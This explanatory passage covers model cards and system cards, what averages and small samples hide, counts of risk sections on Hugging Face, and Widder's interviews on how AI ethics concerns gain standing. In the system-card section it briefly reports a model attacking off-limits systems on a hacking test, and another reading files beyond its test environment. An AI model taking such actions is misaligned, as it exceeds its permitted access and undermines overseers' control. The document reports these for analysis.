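Crisan and colleagues proposed an interactive card on which readers could enter their own sentences, or define their own groups, and see how the model performed. This would help with the toxicity scorer, because a user could type in the harmless sentence that the system had flagged and a sceptic could watch the system flag it again. But they designed the card for analysts who use language models in their work, and the woman at the gate could not so easily reproduce what happens to her.

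### What averages hide and small samples leave open

Disaggregated evaluation is the template's main protection for people whose results an average would hide. Suppose a developer tests a face-recognition system on one image each of 10,000 people, 200 of whom belong to one group. The system makes 200 errors in all, including 40 on that group, and four of those 40 are on a subgroup of ten people.

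| People in the test | Images | Errors | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Everyone outside the group | 9,800 | 160 | 1.6% | 1.4% to 1.9% |
| The group | 200 | 40 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| The subgroup | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% |

Readers can't tell from the overall error rate of 2% that the system fails one group a fifth of the time. If that group had fared as well as everyone else, the overall rate would have been 1.6%, and few readers would question the difference. Once the developer reports the results by group, the failure is obvious, and a member of the group who complains has strong evidence to support her.

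The last column gives the uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The Wilson method copes well with small samples. For an observed error rate *p* in *n* images, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval for the whole group is fairly narrow, but the one for the subgroup is so wide that it is hard to do much with.

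Developers have good reason to look at small subgroups. Mitchell and colleagues cite Crenshaw's account of Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman who took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries it hired were white women, and the Black factory workers were men. The judges had rejected a true complaint on the basis of accurate figures for women and for Black people.

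However, combining characteristics quickly shrinks the sample in each category. If the developer divides the group's 200 images by two sexes, five age bands and two kinds of lighting, each of the twenty categories has ten images on average. Suppose a woman in the subgroup with four errors complains that the system treats people like her worse than the rest of her group. Her subgroup's true error rate could be 40% or even 60%, which would support her complaint, but it could also be 20%, the same as for the group as a whole. The test does show that her subgroup fares worse than people outside the group, but it can neither confirm nor refute her claim about differences within the group. With 100 images and 40 errors, the interval would shrink to between 31% and 50%, and she would have good evidence for her complaint.

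A perfect score can mislead even more. If the system had made no errors on the ten images, the Wilson interval would still extend to 28%, so the true error rate could be well above the average. But the smile detector's card uses another method, the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random draws from the test images. If the system makes no errors on the test images, every draw is also free of errors, and the basic bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A manager who saw that in a card might think the developer had ruled out the woman's complaint, even though the developer had hardly tested it.

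Smaller categories also make it easier to work out who was in the test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that future work could use differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to results. The noise would distort the results most for small categories, where they are already least certain.

### System cards in late 2026

System cards have room for what people outside the company report, and some use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, has a section based on users' complaints. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and removed details that could identify the users. It then measured how often Astra made any error in the same situations, and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The same heading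 appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, so the test seems to be routine.

The second measure credits users with knowledge, because what they flagged becomes the mistake to avoid. But users flag answers for being wrong, and a wrong answer may have harmed nobody. Only users can flag an answer, which excludes a person whose employer or doctor relied on it. The card shows readers how often the model was wrong, but not what happened to anyone as a result.

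OpenAI also tests how Astra handles mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users. Using simulated users avoids exposing people in distress to a faulty model. The score is the percentage of the model's messages that comply with company policy. Because the policy defines what counts as a failure, the score cannot capture harm caused by a message that complied with it, though a user's own account could.

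OpenAI keeps revising its cards after release. The Astra card's change log has six entries for September 2026, one of which corrects scores on a health test that OpenAI had misconfigured. None of the six concerns a complaint from a user or anyone else, although OpenAI could add a complaint as easily as it corrects a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has a change log.

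One real event had a large effect on the Astra card. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. It also built a new test of whether a model stuck on a very hard hacking task would attack off-limits systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. The card refers readers to OpenAI's own technical report for an account of the incident. An incident can therefore change what a company measures without the affected party's account appearing beside the results.

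Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, but no heading in its detailed table of contents refers to complaints or accounts from affected people. It directs readers to a support page for contact. Its section "Reports from pilot use" covers Anthropic's monitoring of the model inside the company. The section also describes an incident that an outside testing partner noticed, in which the model exploited a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and published it for transparency. So an outsider's report can get into a system card, though this outsider was working with the company at the time.

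The card also includes first-person accounts, but they come from the model. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances and lists the questions in an appendix. The most common concern was whether the model's reports were valid, since training might have produced the positive answers. It is doubtful that such answers are testimony, because even Lackey's loose definition requires a speaker who intends to convey something. Anthropic still published these accounts, with a warning about their reliability, in a chapter of more than 25 pages on the model's welfare. It could also publish accounts from people who say that the model harmed them, with a similar warning.

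Anthropic also relies on first-hand accounts in its risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which participants used the model for scientific tasks. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Anthropic reported these statements as evidence of what the model can do. A claim about what one could not have done is harder to check than a claim that a gate stayed shut eleven times, so a general distrust of first-hand accounts cannot explain why complaints get less space. The main difference between the participants and the woman at the gate is that the company had asked for the participants' views.

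Self-protection by companies does not fully explain it either. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents a scheme for scoring how complete a developer's documentation is, designed with regulators and the public in mind. The three researchers work at universities and had no product to defend. Safety evaluations carry 25% of the marks, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, carry 20%. The scheme has no row for complaints, incidents or even a contact address, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning anyone its model had harmed.

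### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Governments have also begun to standardise what developers write down. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers general information about the model and its developer, the model's properties, how the developer distributes and licenses it, and its intended and acceptable uses. It also covers the training process, the data for training, testing and validation, computing power and energy use.

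The form has no field for complaints or for testimony from affected people. It doesn't ask for test scores either, so the omission isn't evidence that its drafters preferred measurement to experience. They wrote it to describe the model in technical terms to the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model, and they covered serious incidents in a separate chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign the code also agree to publish contact details, but the purpose is to let the AI Office and those other companies request the documentation. Unlike the original model card, the form does not include affected people among its intended readers.

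## What do published model cards say about harm?

Most published model cards contain nothing specific about harm, although the template gives developers room to write about it. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) report the largest count in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. In July 2024 they downloaded every available card from Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models. About 40% of the 765,973 models on the site had no card. They searched the existing cards for sections on topics such as risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, misuse and safety.

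| Model cards on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards with substantive risk information | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards left after removal of duplicate risk text | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections had no substantive content. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the default template's request for risk details in place, unanswered. Others only referred readers to a related model's card.

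The copying may be innocent. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adapted from older ones, and that their developers reuse the original risk section. If someone adapts a general language model to summarise medical notes, the original's biases probably remain, so the old warning may still be accurate. But it can't describe anything that happened to a patient after the adaptation.

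An empty risk section doesn't show that anyone was disbelieved, or even that anyone complained. Most models on Hugging Face have few users. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2,942,466 models on the site, and only 97,940 (about 3%) had more than 100 downloads. A hobbyist who uploads a model that nobody else uses probably has no harm to report, and may leave the section blank to save effort.

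More popular models have fuller cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 Hugging Face cards from October 2022. Developers had filled in a limitations section in 17.4% of all the cards, compared with 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. For evaluation sections, the figures were 15.4% and 47%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites another study that found better documentation for the 1,000 most downloaded models than for the bottom 1,000. Even among the top 100, most cards had no limitations section, while 81% had a section on training.

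Rao and colleagues also analysed the 2022 cards and found that the share with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14% by 2024. Their figures suggest that the share with substantive risk information fell much more steeply, from about 13% (4,179 cards) to 2.1%. They give two different totals for the 2022 risk sections, and the larger one would make this fall steeper still. The number of cards with substantive risk information more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. If cards with an unanswered template did not count as having a risk section, the 2024 share with one would be about 2.4% instead of 14%.

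When developers did fill in the limitations section in 2022, they wrote mostly about technology. Liang and colleagues found that 30.1% of these sections discussed the limits of the data and 27.2% the limits of the model, such as the longest text it could process. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6% of the sections overall, but in 89.2% of those for the top 100 models. A typical disclaimer was that a medical model should not be used as a diagnostic tool. This is useful to a doctor choosing software, but she can't learn from it whether anyone has already ignored the warning and what happened to the patient.

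The test results in the 2022 cards were mostly averages over a whole dataset, so a woman whose face a system kept rejecting would usually have found neither her experience nor her group's error rate in the card.

### How a language model sorted the risks

Rao and colleagues had too many cards to read closely, so they used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to pick out each risk and rewrite it as a short phrase, such as "makes mistakes". On a sample of 50 cards, its output agreed with human annotators' 90% of the time. They then used it to sort the risks into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from academic and industry work. GPT-4o classified each risk three times, and they kept a category only if it chose that category at least twice.

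The classifications matched human ones for 84% of a small sample of 50 risks, with an interval of 71% to 92% by the Wilson method. More reassuringly, GPT-4o matched 83% of the labels that people had already given to the risks in the MIT repository. Many mismatches were borderline cases, because a single risk can belong to several categories. One entry, for example, covered false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. Rao and colleagues checked their finished catalogue by hand and judged less than 1% of the classifications to be wrong. The method is good enough to establish large differences between categories, but classification errors could easily produce a gap of two or three percentage points.

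The method would also have hidden any testimony in the cards. Suppose a developer had quoted the woman at the workplace gate about her eleven late arrivals and the suspicious guards. GPT-4o was asked to extract risks, so it might have reduced her account to "fails to recognise some faces", which would look the same as a developer's guess about what could go wrong. The study therefore gives no count of first-hand reports, and its figures do not show that there were none.

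A few people could make that count in a month by reading the 2,672 distinct risk sections and recording every account of an actual event, who gave it, and whether the developer accepted it. The sections average about 760 characters each, or roughly two million in total, which is the length of three or four novels. The count would miss any accounts outside the risk sections.

### Developers' warnings and recorded incidents

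Next, Rao and colleagues compared the risks in the cards with harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed in practice. Contributors submit news reports, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. By January 2025 the database had 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports. GPT-4o sorted the incidents into the same seven categories.

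| Category | Share of risk mentions in cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The cards miss a lot of recorded harm. Malicious use accounts for more than 20% of the incidents but only 4% of the developers' risk mentions. Most of these incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer of a text-to-video model came close to naming this danger by listing the risk that the model "outputs realistic faces", but a buyer would learn little from that about who might get hurt or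 how.

Developers know their models' technical faults from building and testing them, whereas fraud depends on what a criminal decides to do. Developers could still have foreseen the danger, since 17% of the researchers' risks in the MIT repository concerned malicious use. Victims' reports could also have alerted them, but someone who has lost money to a deepfake may not know which model produced it. She would complain to the police or her bank, and the developer might never hear of it.

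However, developers raise discrimination more often than any other risk, whereas one would expect them to avoid the subject if they were systematically suppressing what marginalised people say about AI. Discrimination also makes up a larger share of their risk mentions than of the incidents. Part of this gap arises because the large number of malicious incidents lowers every other category's share of incidents. But when malicious use is excluded from both counts, discrimination still accounts for 46% of the risk mentions and 35% of the incidents.

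Copied warnings don't seem to explain the result either. The comparison counts all 37,401 risk mentions, including duplicates, so a bias warning that a thousand developers copied would count a thousand times. But Rao and colleagues report the same 44% for their catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks.

Discrimination is the risk that developers discuss most often, which is good evidence against a simple story of suppression. But that evidence comes from a small minority of developers, since about 98% of the cards had no substantive risk information. A developer can also warn that a model "may be biased" and still disbelieve someone who says it treated her unfairly. Such a warning takes little effort to write, though she could at least point to it when she complains.

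The incident database is an imperfect standard for judging the cards because it consists of news reports rather than collected testimony, and so depends on what journalists choose to cover. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media bias may affect it and that slow or diffuse harms are less likely to reach the news. The database includes a fake video of a US congressman, but journalists probably wouldn't cover a gate that makes one employee late eleven times. If they often miss this kind of everyday discrimination, discrimination's true share of harm is higher than 27%, and the developers' 44% may be closer to the truth than the database's figure.

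Neither column of the table comes directly from the people harmed. Rao and colleagues note that their comparison lacks the views of end users and affected communities, among other groups. The gaps between the columns therefore show where developers' expectations differ from news coverage, and affected people might have had different priorities from both.

Some of the same researchers have built a tool that could bring recorded harms into model cards (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *RiskRAG*). It drafts a risk report for a model by retrieving relevant material from the 2,672 distinct cards and from 649 incidents in the database. The researchers asked 50 developers to make the case for adopting an AI model in hiring, and 74% preferred the tool's report to an ordinary card for this task. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models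 for work in the media industry, and the tool's reports led them to decide more cautiously. These results suggest that recorded incidents can be useful in a card, but the tool draws on events that reached the news, and neither study tested whether its reports made anyone more willing to believe a person with a complaint.

### Later counts and a suspicious zero

Mamirov and colleagues, who devised the scoring scheme for documentation, also examined 100 Hugging Face cards in 2025. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, far more than the 14% with any risk section in the 2024 count. More than 90% covered technical matters such as the model's architecture. The sample was small and spanned different types and sizes of model, whereas the 2024 count included every card on the site, hundreds of thousands of them for obscure models. The researchers counted a subject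 as present even if the card only mentioned it, and they found that many treatments of safety and bias were superficial.

They identified eleven subjects that recurred across the 100 cards, including limitations, intended use and training data. Complaints, incidents and the experiences of affected people were not among them. This is the most direct evidence about omission in these studies, because the list came from what developers had written. A few cards could still have contained a complaint without making it a recurring subject.

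The same 100 cards used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Rao and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both counted sections by searching for keywords, which can miss sections with unusual names. For example, a search for "risk" or "limitations" would miss a description of a model's failures under the heading "Things to watch out for". The true share of cards that discuss harm is therefore probably somewhat higher than the large counts suggest.

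The largest recent study has a more serious version of this problem. Erfan and colleagues generated an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and documentation, for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They then checked which fields had content. The technical limitations field had content in 16.74% of cases, the safety risks field in 9.76%, and the ethical considerations and intended use fields in 0.00%.

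The zeros for ethics and intended use cannot mean that none of the 97,940 cards discussed these topics, because at least one card does. The card for Google's small language model *gemma 3 270m* has sections called "Intended Usage" and "Ethical Considerations and Risks". The model had nearly 1.4 million downloads in a single month, and Erfan and colleagues name Gemma 3 among the families whose inventories got the highest scores. The field for performance metrics also came out at zero, although the Gemma card has pages of test results.

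Other counts make the zero equally hard to believe. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports that Pepe and colleagues found information about bias in 18% of 159,000 Hugging Face models, and that another study found ethical information in fewer than 10%.

The software that generated the inventories is almost certainly at fault. Its maker, the software-security organisation OWASP, explains on the tool's page that much of the information about models is unstructured and that the tool organises what is available. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The software can also overstate how much is documented. It recorded a description for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of these descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

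The zero does matter to anyone who relies on such inventories instead of reading the cards. A company that checks models automatically could conclude that a developer had given no ethical warning when the card contained one in plain English. If developers began to include reports of harm in their cards as ordinary prose, this kind of software could miss those too.

### What developers write when they write about harm

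The Gemma card is a good example of how a large company fills in these sections. Google writes that such models "can reflect socio-cultural biases embedded in the training material" and that people can misuse them to produce false or harmful text. It recommends monitoring and safeguards to other developers. The card discusses potential harms and mentions mechanisms for users to flag misuse, but it doesn't describe any particular person whom a Gemma model has harmed or any complaint that led to a change.

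The card is more definite about test results. Google reports "minimal policy violations" across all sizes of the model, and major improvements on earlier Gemma models in child safety, content safety and harmful representations of groups. One sentence at the end of a paragraph discloses that the safety tests used only English prompts, although the Gemma 3 family supports more than 140 languages. A reader who missed that sentence would not realise that these results are almost no evidence against a Swahili speaker who says that the model produced abuse about her community.

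Model cards that discuss ethics usually seem to offer forecasts and precautions. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites an analysis of the ethical content of 256 cards, in which the most common themes were how the model might behave badly, what it was for and how to reduce the risks. Relying on forecasts and precautions is understandable when a model is released, but it is harder to excuse after years of use, since Hugging Face lets developers revise a card at any time.

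People do complain on Hugging Face, but on its discussion pages. *When Models Meet Users* studies what they write there about language models. As Erfan and colleagues summarise it, users' concerns include difficulty getting access, poor output, complicated installation and inadequate documentation. These complaints come from people trying to run a model themselves. A job applicant rejected by an employer who used the same model to help decide would probably not know the discussion page existed.

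One experiment has tested whether the contents of a card affect how people treat a model. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately relative to the control group. People therefore seem to respond to cards, which they would have to do for a card to make them doubt a complaint. But the experiment measured only downloads, which could have risen because the new cards explained how to use the models.

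## Do numbers count for more than experience in AI ethics work?

A concern appears in a model card only if someone inside the organisation thinks it worth writing down. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, studied how technologists decide which ethical concerns are legitimate. He found that people gained some standing for ethics work by making it look quantitative and automatic, while concerns drawn from personal experience were often disregarded. He also argued that model cards help to maintain this difference. Of the published work, his paper comes closest to arguing that AI documentation makes people discount testimony.

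### What technologists told Widder

Widder interviewed 75 technologists remotely between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked in companies, from start-ups to multinationals. Many worked on open-source projects, several were academics, and a smaller group were activists who questioned the local development of policing and prison technology. Fifty-seven identified as men, 13 as women and four as non-binary, and one declined to say. He chose people for what they were likely to know and found others through them. This is a good way to reach employees who have complained at work, but it can't show how common their experiences are.

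Most interviews lasted about an hour, and Widder adapted his questions to each person. Some participants described ethical concerns that they had raised with their employers without result. Widder used inductive thematic analysis to draw themes from the transcripts. He trained in computer science and has organised against surveillance technology. He doesn't present his reading of the interviews as neutral, and he accepts that other researchers might interpret them differently.

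When Widder asked which work felt like a chore, people most often named the paperwork for releasing a new system, which often included a model card. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release process for one product, and her colleagues left it to her from then on. People who see a model card as a chore are unlikely to look for complaints to put in it.

Another engineer wanted to make the work more objective. He disliked how much of his organisation's model card depended on his own understanding, because if someone else filled it in, "his answer might be different". His team was building software that would run the model on the data and calculate numbers for the card. He had not decided whether the process needed a person.

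He has a point about test results. Two people who run the same model on the same images should get the same error rate, so that readers can compare models. But when two people disagree about who could get hurt, the reason may be that one of them knows more. An engineer who once worked as a security guard might foresee how guards will treat an employee whom the gate keeps rejecting, and a colleague might not. Software that calculates scores from a model and a dataset can't supply that knowledge, so it can fill in the test sections of a card but not the free-text ones.

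Other participants cited outside sources to give their points authority. In one group discussion that Widder watched, people kept citing popular books and a half-remembered study from the 1990s. In a later conversation, one of them mentioned the AI Incident Database. Widder suggests that accounts of harm seem more legitimate to technologists once someone has collected and structured them. If so, the accounts can still be taken seriously, but the person harmed depends on someone else to collect and structure them.

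### The grey hands

Widder's most detailed example of a failed complaint comes from a woman who worked on virtual-reality software and was the only woman of colour on her team. She wanted the software to let users choose the skin colour of the hands they saw in the headset, and to work for people with one hand. A well-known competitor already offered both. She first cited research papers on how diversity brings users back to a product. When that failed, she told her colleagues what she had noticed while using the system: "I don't have white skin and the device did".

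She was afraid they would put this down to her being a woman of colour, and she didn't press hard because she didn't want to "rock the boat too much". The team built neither feature and made the hands grey, which she disliked and called a "colorblind" outcome. She was told that nobody had asked for such features. She had asked for them herself, and Widder takes "nobody" to mean no paying customer.

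Widder compares the developer's position with that of the complainants in *Complaint!* (2021), Sara Ahmed's study of people who complained about harassment in universities. As he relates it, universities could make sense of a complaint only if it came with "evidence that took the right form". Some complainants had to show hurt to be heard, while others found that any emotion counted against them. Ahmed also writes that "to become a complainer is to become the location of a problem". Administrators may think a student is too close to the harassment to be objective, although that closeness is how she recognised the pattern. Similarly, the developer noticed the white hands because of her own skin colour, and she feared that her skin colour would also discredit her.

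However, the developer's colleagues applied a standard of customer demand, which a few angry letters from large clients might have met without any statistics. The research papers were the more official kind of evidence, and they failed too. She described no model card and no measurement that counted against her, so this isn't really a case of numbers defeating experience. Widder heard only her side, and her team may also have had reasons of cost or time that she didn't mention.

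Another of his interviews supports this commercial reading. A developer of a body-scanning health product said that his team had tried the scans on themselves and taken care over how users might feel on seeing the results. They designed a tutorial that warned people they might be shocked and explained each measurement. Personal experience did shape this product, but the whole team shared it, and the developer linked their care to a passion for the customer. The woman with the white virtual hands was alone in her experience, and her colleagues did not see it as one that customers might share.

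Several women told Widder that who is in the room makes a difference. One found that in a women-only discussion of AI ethics, harm from technology felt like part of people's lives and not "an abstract intellectual conversation". Another, who had given birth, remembered a technology ethics class in which men had signed up to lead the discussion of an article about Google detecting pregnancies. Nobody acknowledged that some people present might know about pregnancy first-hand.

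### Widder's charge against model cards

Widder argues that ethics work has low status in AI teams, which respect engineering, so people who care about ethics try to win respect by presenting it as a kind of measurement. Model cards have done this successfully, and many practitioners now regard them as good practice. But each success confirms that measurement earns respect, which makes concerns raised without measurements look less like proper ethics than before. Widder concludes that the wide use of model cards risks marginalising lived experience to the same extent that it makes AI ethics legitimate.

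He takes his theory from Dotson's 2014 work on epistemic oppression, not from her 2011 account of quieting and smothering. His interviews are therefore evidence about which kinds of complaint have standing among technologists. He doesn't argue that a model card quiets or smothers anyone's testimony.

He also objects to the pretence that numbers come from nowhere, when particular people chose what to count and how, but he doesn't object to quantification "per se". He approves of statistics that document oppression or reveal things too large for one person to see. He calls the measurements that Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made of commercial face-recognition systems crucial and powerful. As a remedy, he proposes what he calls humble technical practices, in which technical workers are open about what their methods can't show.

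The interviews support the first part of this argument better than the last. They show that some technologists look down on ethics work, and that some try to raise its status with numbers. But Widder could not show that model cards lower the standing of experience, because he didn't compare teams that use cards with teams that don't, or the same team before and after it adopted them. The woman in virtual reality might have received the same answer from a company that didn't use model cards.

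His participants were also technologists. Some were affected by a technology, as she was, but the study doesn't cover what happens when someone outside the industry brings a complaint to a developer. An outsider has less access than an employee but may also have less to lose by complaining.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that AI ethics gains legitimacy only to the extent that personal experience loses it. Buolamwini turned her own experience into figures that reached the US Congress, and people who later told similar stories were more likely to be believed. Measurement can make the experiences it covers more credible while doing nothing for the credibility of others, or even reducing it. And even if numbers had never given AI ethics any standing, companies might still have ignored personal accounts.

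Model cards can only have the effect Widder fears if people take them seriously, and many of those who fill in such documents don't. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI ("RAI") practices. Its data scientists largely ignored the templates for assessing risk. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template, and a different team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. Clients may trust these documents more than the employees do, because they didn't see how the team wrote them.

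### Why organisations like numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that people turn to numbers when others don't trust their judgement. An official who faces suspicious outsiders does better to follow a rule anyone can check, so that the decision seems to come from the rule and not from her. Porter's examples include the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed detailed cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and private interests were attacking its projects. On his account, people in a weak position can use numbers to protect themselves, just as the powerful can use them as a tool.

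AI ethics staff are often in a weak position, and some use numbers in this way. *Investigating Practices* is hard to use as evidence of a belief in measurement, because the people who produced the scores had doubts about them.

In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), an interview and workshop study, one product manager described scoring teams from 1 to 10 on matters such as explainability and fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Another always showed engineers something quantitative as a "trick to communicate", but didn't think numbers were necessarily the best way to represent fairness. A third admitted that the figures often represented the harm poorly and lost much of the nuance.

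A data scientist in the same study found a way to get fairness questions accepted without a score. After the company had repeatedly rejected fairness checklists, the team added the checklist questions to a privacy questionnaire that every product team already had to complete. This is another example of Ahmed's point about the right form, which here was an existing questionnaire.

Numbers also make unlike things comparable. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, defines commensuration as turning different qualities into one common measure, as a price does. This simplifies decisions, but whatever the measure leaves out becomes easy to ignore. Some people also object to the comparison itself. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the Yavapai people's land. The Yavapai refused to treat the land as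 one cost among others because it was part of who they were.

Commensuration happens in AI teams too. A data scientist who worked on content moderation told van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, that her team had chosen a measure called the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number". For a system that removes abusive posts, the score is

F1 = 2*R* / (2*R* + *M* + *W*),

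where *R* is the number of abusive posts it rightly removes, *M* the number it misses, and *W* the number of innocent posts it wrongly removes. Suppose two systems each face the same 100 abusive posts, among many innocent ones.

| | Abusive posts removed | Abusive posts missed | Innocent posts removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| System B | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0.67 |

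The systems get the same score but hurt different people. Someone who receives constant threats has reason to prefer System B, while someone whose innocent posts about the abuse she suffered keep getting removed has reason to prefer System A. A manager who looks only at the F1 score can't tell that her complaint is more likely under System B. The data scientist knew that her team could report the two kinds of error separately, but she thought this wouldn't help people to understand. Her aim was reasonable, since people need to understand a number before they find it persuasive.

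A model card can solve part of this problem by listing every type of error, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended. But *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that including all possible metrics, a strategy it attributes to the model card proposal, doesn't settle which metrics are right. Somebody still has to justify the choice. More test data won't show whether missed threats are worse than lost posts, but people who have suffered either can at least describe what it was like.

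*The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (2023) describes an attempt to bring such knowledge into a large technology company. Product teams mostly wanted to quantify fairness, often by sorting people into demographic groups and testing performance on each. Members of the roundtable showed technical staff other ways to look at the problem, explaining, for instance, that better performance wouldn't remove people's distrust of how companies use data about sensitive social attributes.

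### When experience persuades people

Other research has found the opposite of what Widder's argument would suggest. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour in AI products. One senior technical lead said business owners don't see numbers and graphs about an unfair model as a tangible risk, and that users' bad experiences "work way better than numbers". Five of the 12 said a major reason to involve users was to collect quotations that could persuade colleagues.

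Both findings can be true. Engineers may respond to scores, while managers who are responsible for a product's reputation may respond to an upset customer. But the division isn't perfect. A user-experience researcher in the same study said the engineers were confident in their model and rarely talked to researchers, but that bringing in users' voices gave her access to the people building the product.

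Both samples are also biased towards their studies' conclusions, so neither study shows what is typical. All 12 practitioners in the auditing study had already tried involving users, so they probably thought users were worth hearing. Some of Widder's participants had seen their employers ignore their concerns.

More recent evidence suggests that product teams rely heavily on impressions. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models, mostly outside the big AI labs. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 consulted experts. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which developers try the product informally to see how it feels. Thirteen used automated tests, but one participant called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes.

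However, developers can believe a complaint without knowing how to act on it. One team asked a young Black woman to try its chatbot, and she found it patronising. The developer who described this hadn't found it patronising himself, but he accepted her verdict and said the team had to do something about it. Her remark didn't show whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its answers. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and found it in 17 of their 19 interviews. So when a complaint leads to no change, the developers may still have fully believed the person who made it.

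Scores can be just as ineffective. Another participant's team measured how well a product's answers matched its source documents. When she asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, nobody would answer. She suspected they might ignore results they didn't like.

Some researchers who value informal impressions try to turn them into scores. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that people who test models by feel look for much the same qualities they say benchmarks miss. It then presents software that automates this kind of testing by taking a short description of a user, rewriting test questions to suit that person and judging the answers from her point of view. This may well be better than a standard benchmark, but the user no longer judges the answers herself.

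Stories can also hold the attention of technologists who find ethics templates tedious. Nahar and colleagues gave 29 practitioners short stories about how an AI system might cause harm. Those who saw vivid and surprising stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who saw plainer ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. But a language model had written the stories, so they weren't testimony, and the experiment didn't compare stories with numbers. It also suggests that real complainants may be at a disadvantage, because a dull report, such as one about arriving late to work eleven times, may hold people's attention less well than an invented disaster.

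Companies often give fairness low priority, whatever kind of evidence supports it. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 of 26 practitioners said that ordinary performance metrics were used as a substitute for measuring fairness, which fits Widder's concern. But 16 said that functional features came before fairness. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that more than 120 mentioned companies prioritizing other development over responsible AI work. Only two of the 161 used controlled experiments, and 106 used interviews, so most of what researchers know about these workplaces comes from testimony.

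The preference for numbers may not extend to government either. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) criticizes AI policy discussions for frequently leaving out evaluation metrics.

### The GPT-4o update

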